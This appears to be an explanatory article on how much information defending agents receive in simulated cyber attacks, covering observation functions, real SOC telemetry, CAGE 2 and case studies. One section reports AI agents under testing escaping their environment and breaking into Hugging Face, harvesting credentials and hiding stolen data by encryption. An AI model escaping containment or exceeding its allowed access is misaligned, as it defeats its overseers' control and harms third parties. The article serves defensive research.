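# What defending agents are allowed to see in simulated cyber attacks, and how it affects the realism of the test

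## What is a defending agent, and what can a test let it see?

A defending agent is a program that protects a computer network from an intruder without a person deciding each move. It may be a set of hand-written rules, a policy that a machine-learning system learned by trial and error, or a language model with access to security tools. Researchers test such programs by staging an attack on an artificial network and measuring what the intruder achieves and the drawbacks of the defence. The test's designer must first decide what information the agent receives during the attack. This can range from nothing to a complete list of the machines the intruder controls, and a score means little to a reader who does not know what the agent could see.

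### The parties and their tools

A simulated attack involves four parties. The attacking agent, or red agent, plays the intruder, and the defending agent, or blue agent, tries to notice and stop it. Simulated users send mail, open files and log in to servers, as staff and administrators would, and the defending agent has to distinguish the attack from this benign activity. The evaluator builds the network, sets the rules and keeps the ground truth, which is the full record of what the attacker did and which machines it controls. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who built a training framework called FARLAND at the American research organisation MITRE and the National Security Agency, included benign users because a defending agent trained on a network where only the attacker is active can simply learn to react to every event.

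Real defenders work from traces of activity, the most basic of which is the log. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". A login, a program starting or a file changing can each produce an entry. Logs are one part of telemetry, which is all the data that monitoring collects. An alert, unlike a log entry, includes a judgement that the activity looks suspicious. A detection tool sends one when telemetry matches its rules. The tool can raise an alert about something harmless, which is a false positive, or miss a real attack, which is a false negative.

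Much of this telemetry comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records activity and can block it. When planning its use across US federal agencies, the White House (2021) described EDR as continuous monitoring combined with rule-based automated response. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* (2020), a US government standard for such products, requires them to collect at least logins, newly started programs, the code libraries those programs load, and the names of new files.

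Records from many machines then flow into a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store that staff can search. Searches run on a schedule or whenever an investigator needs one, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). The staff who do this work, called the security operations centre (SOC), answer alerts. They also do threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for an intruder without an alert to start from. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes hunting as among the best ways to find intruders whom routine alerting misses.

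Defenders and evaluators use ATT&CK as a shared vocabulary for attacks. MITRE (2026) maintains it as a public knowledge base drawn from real-world observations. It separates tactics, which are an intruder's aims (such as keeping access or stealing passwords), from techniques, which are the means of achieving them. The October 2026 version for enterprise networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Evaluators use this catalogue to script attacking agents, and its detection entries list the kinds of log where a technique can leave a trace.

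### Simulators and ranges

A simulator represents the network as a data structure and computes events, so a "compromise" is a change to one of the structure's entries according to a formula. A cyber range, also called emulation, runs real operating systems and applications, usually on virtual machines, so the attacker's commands execute and real software writes the logs. The added realism makes episodes longer. In FARLAND, a simulated episode took between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, while emulated episodes averaged 10 minutes on a network of 10 machines and could exceed two hours with 100.

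Developers therefore often train in a simulator and hope the skill carries over. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained their agents on two million simulated steps and then tested them on a Swedish range of 37 virtual machines, where the agent could act every 30 seconds. At that pace, training on the range would have taken almost two years. Any loss of performance between the test environment and a real network is called the sim-to-real gap.

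Simulators and ranges also differ in what is easiest to show the agent. A simulator already stores which machines the intruder holds, so designers can pass that directly to the agent, whereas turning it into something like an alert takes extra work. On a range, the monitoring tools supply alerts, but designers have to do more to establish which machines the intruder holds. Nyberg and colleagues had to recover this from the activity log of their automated attack tool, Lore.

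### The observation function

Researchers model the defender's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 25 specialists at a workshop, sets out the standard form. S is the set of possible states of the network, and each state s describes everything true of the network at a given moment, including where the intruder is. A is the set of actions open to the defender, such as isolating a machine or waiting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores how good or bad the outcome is. The observation space Ω contains everything the defender could be shown. The observation function O(o | s, a) gives the probability that the defender receives observation o when the network is in state s and the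 defender has taken action a.

The defending agent never receives s directly. It has only its observations and, if the designer provides one, a memory of earlier observations and actions. The designer decides what the agent sees by choosing O. If O always reveals the state, the agent has nothing to detect and only has to choose a response. If O returns the same observation in every state, the agent learns nothing about the state from what it observes. Every practical design falls between these extremes, if only because a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state, as Hicks and colleagues point out.

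The formula includes the action a because some actions are meant to gather information. An agent that waits sees whatever alerts arrive, but searching a machine's memory can reveal evidence that no alert contains.

A small calculation gives a feel for the stakes. Suppose that 1 machine in 100 is compromised and that a detector raises an alert on 90% of compromised machines. For the false-alert rate, take a figure from Nyberg and colleagues, who ran their range with no attacker and found that each type of attack step had an average 3.3% chance of a false alert per time step when simulated users were active. The probability that a machine with an alert is really compromised is then

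0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.033) ≈ 22%.

Without users, the measured rate was 1.7%, and the answer rises to about 35%. If O gives the agent the simulator's own entry for the machine, the answer is 100%, and the agent never has to weigh the risk of disconnecting a machine that somebody needs.

The POMDP notation does not specify what an observation contains. In *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), the defender receives alert counts, the status of decoy machines and the availability of each host every five seconds. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), it receives partial information about host status and detected attacker sessions. Both papers model the task as a POMDP, but that alone does not make their scores comparable.

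### One intrusion at six levels of visibility

An invented intrusion illustrates the options. The places where its traces can appear are based on *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion to the Australian guidance, and on the entries in ATT&CK.

| Step | What the intruder does | Where a trace can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing mail | Sends a clerk an infected attachment; the clerk opens it, and the intruder controls the laptop | Mail system (sender, recipient, subject, attachment name); the laptop's record of a new program |
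| New account | Uses an administrator right that the clerk still holds to create an account | Account-management log of the domain controller, the server that manages accounts |
| Move to a server | Logs in to the file server with the new account | Login record; record of traffic between the two machines |
| Theft of passwords | Reads passwords from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins | Record of one program opening another's memory; a new file |
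| Copying of data | Sends customer files to an outside address | Firewall record of permitted outgoing traffic |

The two middle steps, creating an account and stealing passwords, are well-known techniques. MITRE's *Create Account* (2020) notes that a new account lets an intruder return without malicious software on the machine. MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) describes the password theft as a sequence in which an abnormal program opens the login process and then writes out what it finds.

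At the lowest level there is no defender. The logs may record evidence of the intrusion, but nobody reads them, and the attack runs until it succeeds or fails by itself. Such runs are a useful baseline. Nyberg and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing. Against an attacker heading straight for one target, it received a lower total penalty than every automated defender, because the others kept shutting down or isolating machines that the organisation needed.

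A defending agent that receives only alerts depends on what the detection rules flag. Suppose the mail filter lets the message through and no rule covers the new account or the login, because administrators create accounts and log in every day. The password theft does trigger a rule, so the agent receives one alert: suspicious memory access, file server, high severity, 14:32. It can cut off the server, but nothing in the alert points to the laptop or the new account, and the intruder still has both. Agents in the Swedish range received little more than this. They had alerts, translated into types of attack step, and an inventory of machines and accounts, and the machine from which the attacker started had no monitoring at all.

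Stored logs let the agent work backwards. It can look up which account was active on the server at 14:32, find the record of that account's creation, and trace it to the clerk's laptop and then to the mail. The store also holds many legitimate logins and new accounts, so the agent has to choose its queries well. The logs also have to cover the right machines. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers. If the intruder created the account through one of the other two, the store has no record of its creation.

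At the next level, the defending agent can also query machines directly. Under the NIAP standard, the EDR component on each machine carries out commands from a central server, for instance to collect files or run an operating-system command. The agent can list the programs running on the laptop, fetch the attachment and take a forensic copy, which is an exact image of a disk or of memory. This may reveal which passwords the intruder took, which the logs may not contain. Each query takes time, and the intruder may start copying data in the meantime. Human teams can also ask users about their behaviour, and the Australian guidance recommends that security staff have the authority to do so. A call to the clerk could settle whether the new account was legitimate.

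A defending agent given the full simulator state sees more than any SOC can. It learns that the laptop is compromised as soon as the attachment runs, and later that the server is compromised too, with no mail to examine and no false alarms to dismiss. Participants in the workshop that Hicks and colleagues ran called such inputs "magic" observations, meaning convenient facts from inside the simulator that no real monitoring tool could reliably produce.

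The attacker's own records can reveal even more, including failed attempts and plans. A defender who read them at the first server login could lock the customer files before the intruder tried to access them. But the records can be wrong about the network, because an intruder can be mistaken about what it has achieved. For example, a FARLAND game can end with the attacker stealing a fake file from a decoy network. Evaluators normally reserve these records for scoring, as Nyberg and colleagues did with Lore's log. *Ask the Expert* (2026) states that its defender does not receive the attacker's internal state or plans, either in training or in use.

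### Too much knowledge and too little

Giving the defending agent knowledge that no real defender has will usually raise its score in the test, because the agent no longer has to detect anything. But the agent then does worse when it has to work from ordinary alerts. Nyberg and colleagues trained two versions of the same learning agent, one on error-free reports of attack steps and one on reports with a 1% rate of false reports and a 1% rate of missed ones. On the range, with users active and the attacker exploring widely, the version trained on error-free reports had an average cost of 14,270, against 8,597 for the version trained with errors. Against a more direct attacker, the average costs were 13,205 and 5,812. Most of the difference came from needless shutdowns and isolations. With the exploring attacker, results for the version trained with errors varied a good deal between runs, but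 its average cost was lower against both attackers.

If a test withholds knowledge that every real defender has, the defending agent scores lower, and readers may mistake its lack of data for a lack of skill. In a test of attacking agents, the same omission makes the attacker look stronger than it is. Missing information may also have affected the comparison with humans on the Swedish range. Five people with experience in log analysis kept average costs below 3,000 against both attackers, between a third and a half of the best learning agent's costs. Better judgement probably explains part of the gap. But the people used the monitoring system's own dashboard, while the agents received alerts sorted into 11 types of attack step, with much of the detail removed. The experiment cannot separate the effect of judgement from the effect of information.

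A defending agent given a large number of irrelevant records may do worse than one given a few good alerts. MITRE warns SOCs about having too little data, and also about having so much that their tools and analysts cannot cope.

Both errors can occur in the same test. Hicks and colleagues observe that inputs taken straight from a simulator's state may include facts an operator could not know while omitting others an operator would normally have. If the agent sees only one entry per machine, "compromised" or "clean", it learns that the laptop is compromised as soon as the clerk opens the attachment. But it doesn't see the mail, the account name or the login history, which an analyst would use to work out how the intruder got in and which account to disable. The resulting score may be too high or too low, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

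## What do defenders of real networks have to go on?

To judge whether a test gave the defending agent too much or too little information, a reader has to compare that information with what a real security team would have had in the same position. A real team has many sources besides system logs, but its logs can be far worse than those a test designer supplies, with gaps that staff may not notice until an intruder has used them.

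### Sources beyond the system log

EDR and network data are the closest to system logs. Firewalls and network sensors record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Network data matter most where EDR cannot run, such as on the firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, recommends traffic analysis for these devices in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

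A SOC also needs facts about its own organisation. An asset inventory lists each machine, its purpose and the person responsible for it. Change records list planned work, such as an upgrade or a batch of new accounts. In the invented intrusion that began on the clerk's laptop, the log entry for the intruder's new account looks much like the entry for a new employee's account. If the change records contain no request for an account that day, the analyst has reason to investigate.

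Threat intelligence is information about intruders' methods and tools, mostly from attacks on other organisations. It may be as simple as a list of internet addresses that a group has used, but it can also describe intruders' habits. Mandiant advises threat hunters to use threat intelligence to distinguish ordinary administration from an intruder using the network's own administrative tools.

Defenders also learn from employees, who report strange emails and logins they don't remember. Analysts can call an account's owner to ask about its activity, but the answer isn't proof. Some intruders impersonate employees on the phone to get past the IT help desk, so analysts have to be sure who is speaking. Intruders got in through voice-based deception in 11% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to exploiting software flaws, at 32%.

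A copy of a suspect machine's memory can reveal malicious code that was never saved as a file, but defenders may have little time to make one. Mandiant describes malware that exists only in the memory of edge devices, where a restart destroys the evidence and storage is often too limited for a normal examination of files.

Defenders can also create a source of evidence in advance by planting decoys, which are machines, files or accounts with no legitimate use. Staff have little reason to touch a decoy, so an alert from one is much more likely to be genuine than an alert about a login to the file server. If a decoy raises no alert, an intruder may still be elsewhere on the network.

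### How real intrusions come to light

Defenders often learn of an attack from someone outside the organisation. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party notified the victim in 34% of cases, and the intruder did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the intruder gave notice 44% of the time, because ransomware gangs want payment. The victim's own staff found 41% of ransomware attacks, and other outsiders reported 15%.

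A test that supplies only the organisation's own telemetry therefore leaves out the outside warnings that started nearly half of these investigations. A warning from the police or a supplier may include an address or the name of a stolen file. The SOC can search for that straight away, without first finding something suspicious among millions of records.

Mandiant's sample includes only intrusions that an outside firm investigated. It leaves out many that a SOC stopped within minutes and all those that nobody discovered, so the shares among all intrusions could be quite different.

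The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. An article on the same data, reposted on longform.social, gives a median of 25 days when outsiders alerted the organisation and nine when it found the intrusion itself.

These periods are very long for a test. An agent that acts every 30 seconds, as the agents on the Swedish range did, would make 40,320 decisions in 14 days and 351,360 in 122 days. Tests compress the attack, so its steps appear close together in the logs. On a real network, weeks of ordinary work may separate the phishing email from the theft of passwords.

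Other parts of an attack have become very fast. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. According to Mandiant, the median time from entry to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as part of the break-in. Real defenders may have to connect events spread over months in some cases and react within a minute in others.

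### Missing, expired and deleted logs

Some of the evidence never reaches a log that the SOC can read. Hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server, often use proprietary operating systems on which standard EDR cannot run. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy the virtual disk of a directory server and extract the organisation's account database from the copy. EDR on the directory server may be working perfectly and still record none of this, because the intruder never logged in to that server.

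In other cases the log exists but stays on the machine, as on the two directory servers in the Australian example. An analyst who doesn't know about such a gap may take an empty search result as a sign that nothing is wrong. Mandiant recommends checking regularly that important systems are sending the telemetry staff expect.

Logs also expire, since storage costs money, and 90 days is a standard retention period. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that lets an intruder return to a network, went undetected for an average of 393 days. In an intrusion that long, a SOC with 90 days of logs would have nothing from the first 303 days. It could see what the intruder did recently but not how the intruder got in, so the same entrance might still be open.

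Finally, Mandiant reports that some intruders clear the system logs and change the dates on files, which makes it nearly impossible to work out when they stole data. The organisation may then have to assume, and announce, the worst case. Defenders can forward records to a central store immediately, before the intruder can reach them, and raise an alert if a machine stops sending. A defending agent can treat missing records as evidence only if it knows that the machine normally sends them, which a folder of log files may not make clear.

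### Storm-0558 and the log that cost extra

In 2023, the discovery of a major espionage operation depended on a single type of log. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and linked the intruders, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China. The group had obtained a 2016 Microsoft key used to sign login tokens, which let users into a service without entering their password again. With the key, the group could forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. It reached the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

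The victims' computers held little evidence of any of this, because the mailboxes were on Microsoft's servers and the intruder had no need to touch a laptop with EDR on it. The mail service accepted the forged passes as valid.

The State Department's SOC noticed the intrusion because it had a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the messages in a mailbox. At the time, Microsoft sold this log only with a premium licence. Department staff had written a detection rule for it, called Big Yellow Taxi, which raised several alerts on 15 June 2023. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

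An organisation with a cheaper licence had no such record, so even the best analysts could not have searched for it. Other victims learned from Microsoft that someone had been in their mail. In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would add more log types to its standard licence at no extra charge. The Board found that Microsoft itself still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had earlier explained that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

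An evaluator who stages this attack has to choose whether to include MailItemsAccessed records in the log store. Without them the agent may have nothing to recognise, and even with them it has to spot an unusual pattern of access, which is difficult but possible. An evaluator who includes every log type by default is testing the agent on the network of a customer who bought the most expensive licence and switched on all logging.

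### Alerts in real volumes

Even a log that reaches the SOC helps only if somebody looks at it. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers four years (2018 to 2022) of network alerts from a working SOC. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 115 million in total. Only about 0.01% related to successful attacks. The rest came from failed attempts or from harmless activity that matched a rule.

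At that rate, a day with 24,000 alerts contains two or three that matter, and a day with 134,000 contains about 13. At one minute per alert, the quieter day would take an analyst 400 hours. A SOC has to filter the alerts, usually by severity, and hope the filter does not remove the real attack.

In the earlier calculation with false-alert rates from the Swedish range, about one alert in five was genuine. Here it is about one in 10,000. The two figures measure different things, but much of the difference comes from the first calculation's assumption that 1 machine in 100 was compromised. Real attacks are rare, while a test usually contains one because the evaluator wants to study it.

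The numbers also help to explain why SOCs need sources other than logs. The odds that a randomly chosen alert from this set relates to a real attack are 1 to 9,999. Each new finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the finding occurs in a real attack than in a harmless case. The ratios below are invented for illustration.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a true attack | Probability |
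|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | – | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| No change record matches the activity | 20 | about 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| The account's owner denies having logged in | 50 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| A memory copy contains a password-stealing tool | 100 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent given whether the attack is real, and actual evidence rarely meets that condition exactly. Still, none of these three findings comes from a stored log. An agent that has only logs would need equally strong evidence from them, or it would have to act at much lower confidence and disconnect many machines unnecessarily.

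Detection tools also miss attacks altogether. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rule sets of three commercial products, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each had rules for between 48% and 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK. A rule for a technique won't necessarily catch every use of it, since intruders can often do the same thing in many ways. No product could cover every technique, because some, such as registering a web address in preparation for an attack, happen entirely outside the victim's machines.

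Since both studies were done, vendors have changed their rules, MITRE has revised ATT&CK, and some SOCs have begun using language models to sort their alerts. But the coverage figures are still a useful check on simulators. A simulator in which every attack step has some chance of raising an alert has broader coverage than these products had.

### One red team, two SOCs

In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advisory AA26-237A, on two exercises it had run at the same time. The same red team, specialists who attack with the owner's permission, targeted two organisations that had asked for the test. CISA did not name them. Organization A provides government services, and Organization B runs water and wastewater systems.

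*One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes how the red team broke into Organization A. They found a web application that still had its default passwords, which let them send email from an internal address. Because staff trusted this address, the red team used it for phishing and gained access to four workstations. Weak default settings then let them issue certificates in the names of privileged users, which they used to take over the Windows domain, the system that manages the organisation's accounts and machines. They then took control of a cloud application with permission to read staff email.

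The red team could tell whether anyone had noticed the attack because the mail they read included the SOC's own. The SOC had received low- and medium-severity EDR alerts about the attack but had not acted on them. Thousands of false positives, some with a higher severity, "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity" (CISA, quoted in Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*).

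The organisation's structure made this worse. It had several SOCs with different EDR products, and the teams could not see each other's consoles. In one exchange that the red team followed, analysts looked into a server but dismissed a genuine alert as a false positive because they could not identify the server's owner or purpose. A good asset inventory, or a colleague who knew the server, might have changed the decision. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of the two organisations did not know about the breach until CISA reported it afterwards.

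At Organization B, three employees clicked a malicious link, which triggered a medium-severity alert that a program had loaded an unexpected code library. Staff examined the alert and isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. This cut the red team's connection, but insiders who knew about the exercise gave the team access to another machine so that it could continue as if nobody had noticed.

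From that machine, the red team found a service account's password in a readable configuration file, took over the domain, and reached sensitive business systems and the cloud. Defenders did not catch it again until it reached a bastion host, a guarded gateway, on the way to the network that controls physical equipment. So the SOC that did well in this exercise still lost its domain, although the red team needed inside help after the first detection.

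The two exercises are not a controlled experiment. IntelFusions describes the SOCs as "under identical pressure", but the phishing mails at Organization A came from a trusted internal sender, and the two organisations had different tools and staff. Nobody can tell from two cases how much of the difference came from alert noise, divided teams or skill.

The comparison does rule out a simple lack of data at Organization A. Its tools raised alerts of roughly the same severity as the one Organization B acted on. An evaluator who counts an attack as detected when any tool raises an alert would have credited Organization A with a detection. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists the obstacles CISA identified as organisational silos, too many technologies and blind spots in cloud platforms.

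A SOC had also failed to respond in an earlier exercise. CISA (2023) reported that an organisation with mature security never detected the red team, even though the red team tried to provoke a response.

### Rebuilding the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber abilities, and they had escaped from the test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and the agents then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

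Hugging Face used language models to sort its security telemetry, and it credits the correlation of several signals with revealing the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a later summary by the IT company noze, gives a less favourable account. It says that several layers of monitoring, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but that the system did not raise their severity as it should have and nobody combined them while the attack was running.

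The two accounts fit together if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face has since made high-severity signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which supports this reading. A defending agent in a test is always on duty, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, when a signal may wait for someone to read it.

While stopping the intrusion, responders recovered some of the attacking agents' own logs, which gave the investigation an unusual advantage. The logs came from an outside computing service that the agents had used as their base. Responders matched them with Hugging Face's logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging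 Face* reproduces long extracts from it.

Most of those actions failed. The agents tried many routes, changed methods when blocked, and returned to earlier leads, so the defenders faced thousands of unsuccessful routes alongside the successful one. Tests often create noise by adding ordinary users, but here much of the noise was malicious activity from the attacker. A defending agent that had only learned to separate malicious from harmless events would still have had to work out which malicious ones had succeeded.

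Language models made the reconstruction practical. According to Hugging Face, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company's staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers. A real defender may therefore also lack access to a capable model that will process malicious code, while test designers can assume that the defender has one.

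The investigators had the records but could not read all of them directly, because the agents had split, encrypted and compressed the data they sent. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. Once the investigators had reproduced the encryption key, they recovered four times as many. They would not have needed to do this work if a script had written each attack step as a clear line of text.

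In a simulated attack, the attacker's own logs would count as a magic observation if the defending agent could read them. Hugging Face's responders obtained such logs from a real intruder, but the logs were incomplete and came late, through an intervention outside the responders' own network. An evaluator could reasonably give an agent similar logs when testing how it investigates an attack afterwards, but not when testing whether it notices the attack in time, because the logs would reveal the attack.

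### Where a logs-only defender has less, and where it has more

A defending agent that can only search stored logs has less context than an analyst. It cannot call the clerk, look up who owns a server, or check whether somebody planned the change, unless the designer adds those records to the store. It also gets no warnings from people outside the network and cannot collect new evidence. If the logs don't include a copy of the laptop's memory, the agent cannot take one, whereas a SOC can do so while the machine is still running.

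In other respects the same agent may be better off than most SOCs. A designer who generates the logs can easily give it records from every machine, in one format, in one store, from before the attack began until after it ended. Organization A's analysts could not search across their organisation's consoles. Victims of BRICKSTORM with 90 days of logs no longer had records of how the intrusion began. In many organisations, records from cloud services also arrive minutes or hours late, a serious delay if an intruder can hand over access in 22 seconds. An agent that receives a finished set of logs does not have this delay.

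These errors affect different parts of the job, so they do not cancel out. Complete and orderly logs mainly make an attack easier to find, while missing context mainly makes it harder to decide whether a suspicious event is harmless and how to respond. The main exception is the lack of outside warnings, which help a real SOC find attacks. An agent with ideal logs and no context could therefore flag more of the intruder's steps than a real team would, but also disconnect more uncompromised machines.

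Whether a simulation gives the defending agent too much or too little information also depends on the attack. If a replay of the attack on Organization A puts all alerts in one store with little noise, the agent has a large advantage over the real analysts, even if it can't find out who owns the server. If a replay of Storm-0558 includes MailItemsAccessed, the agent has the evidence that most victims lacked. But if a replay of the Hugging Face intrusion provides only the company's own logs, in their original encrypted form, the agent has less to work with than the people who reconstructed the intrusion.

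## What have simulators shown the defender, and how much does it matter?

Much of the research on defending agents uses simulators rather than real logs, and everything the defender sees of a simulated machine may fit into a few bits. The agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually come to prefer actions that lead to a higher total reward. The simulator's designer writes the observation function as code, so researchers can change it and measure the effect on the score.

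### Two fields per machine in CAGE 2

The most widely used simulator of this kind is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers still use the second challenge, CAGE 2, which dates from 2022. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses it because so many other researchers had.

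*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, which is played on a network that supports a factory. The network has 13 machines in three subnets: ordinary user machines, servers, and an operational subnet with one server that the factory cannot do without. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from there. To win, the attacker has to discover other machines, scan them for weaknesses, break in, gain administrator rights and then disrupt the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the layout and takes the shortest path, while another, Meander, explores each subnet before moving to the next.

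At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malware or restore the machine to a clean state. Removal fails once the attacker has administrator rights. Restoring works even then, but it interrupts the machine's service, so the defender loses 1 point. The defender also loses 0.1 points per step for each compromised user machine, 1 for each compromised server and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server, so a perfect score is 0.

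In the standard view, each machine has two fields, Activity and Compromised. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program fills them in by comparing each machine's connections and files with a record from the start of the game and applying fixed rules to any difference.

| Field | Value | When the machine gets this value |
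|---|---|---|
| Activity | None | Nothing differs from the starting record |
| Activity | Scan | More than two connections and two open local ports, or any anomaly that does not count as an exploit |
| Activity | Exploit | A connection to a known malicious port, or more than two connections with only one local port open |
| Compromised | No | No sign of compromise so far, or the defender has restored the machine |
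| Compromised | Unknown | The defender's last action there was to remove malware |
| Compromised | User | Activity shows an exploit |
| Compromised | Privileged | The machine contains malicious files |

Two bits encode each field, so the view of the whole network takes 52 bits. The rules do much of the detection before the agent sees anything. They depend on a reliable starting record, but staff on a real network install software and open new connections every day, so a difference from last week's record is weak evidence of an intrusion. The rules also depend on someone having already decided which files are malicious. In Sandoval and colleagues' example, the simulator's more detailed output includes an unsigned file called "escalate.exe" in a temporary folder, but few intruders would leave a file so easy to identify as malicious.

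### Does the defender see the attacker's moves?

Researchers who have worked with CAGE 2 disagree about how much it reveals to the defender. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), who have extended CybORG for their own research, write in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that the defender by default always observes the attacker's actions and so has "perfect visibility". Sandoval and colleagues write that the defender never has direct access to information about the attacker and sees only the effects of the attacker's actions. They also note that simulated users cause activity, so not every detected event comes from an attack.

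Le and Stadler (2025) give the most detailed account in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*. They reconstructed the observation function from the documentation, the source code and their own experiments. In their model, the defender always sees a scan. An attempted break-in raises an alarm with a certain probability, and otherwise looks like another scan. When the attacker gains administrator rights, the defender sees nothing unless it analyses that machine, and the analysis is always correct.

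The defender has less than "perfect visibility", since one important step produces no alarm, but its view is still far better than a SOC's. Le and Stadler's model has no benign users, and an alarm always means that the attacker has done something. In the working SOC that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied, about one alert in 10,000 related to a successful attack.

### How an alert changes the defender's belief

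An agent that cannot see the state has to estimate it. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent assigns to state s. After it takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief in each possible state s′ is

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the transition function, and η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the attacker may have got to. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely.

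For a single machine whose condition does not change, the transition part drops out. Suppose the prior chance of compromise is 10%, and in each step an alert appears with probability 15% if the machine is compromised and 2% if it is clean. After one alert, the chance of compromise is

0.10 × 0.15 / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.033 ≈ 45%.

After a step with no alert, it is

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.085 / 0.967 ≈ 8.8%.

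An alert is strong evidence that a machine is compromised, but the agent learns little from silence, because a compromised machine is silent 85% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent needs 17 silent steps in a row before its belief that the machine is compromised falls below 1%. With a perfect detector (100% detection and 0% false alarms), the agent knows after one step whether the machine is compromised.

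The same numbers show why memory matters.

| What has happened | Belief with memory | Belief from the latest step alone |
|---|---|---|
| One alert | 45% | 45% |
| Two alerts in a row | 86% | 45% |
| An alert, then silence | 42% | 8.8% |

An agent without memory forgets a useful clue as soon as the next step shows no sign of the attack. It would lose nothing with a perfect detector, so a test with one cannot show whether an agent uses its history well.

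The belief also affects what the agent should do. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a server and 1 point for each step a server stays compromised. If the agent believes a server is 45% likely to be compromised, waiting loses an expected 0.45 points per step, so restoring makes up for the lost point within three steps, even if the attacker would not have spread. At 8.8%, this takes 12 steps. For a user machine at 45%, it takes 22 steps.

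Le and Stadler tested how much a better estimate of the network's state helps the defender. Their model of CAGE 2 has around 10³⁹ states, far too many to update the estimate exactly, so their agent uses a particle filter. It keeps a sample of possible states, runs each one forward in a copy of the simulator, and keeps those that produce the observation it received. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) had combined a particle filter with a search through possible future moves.

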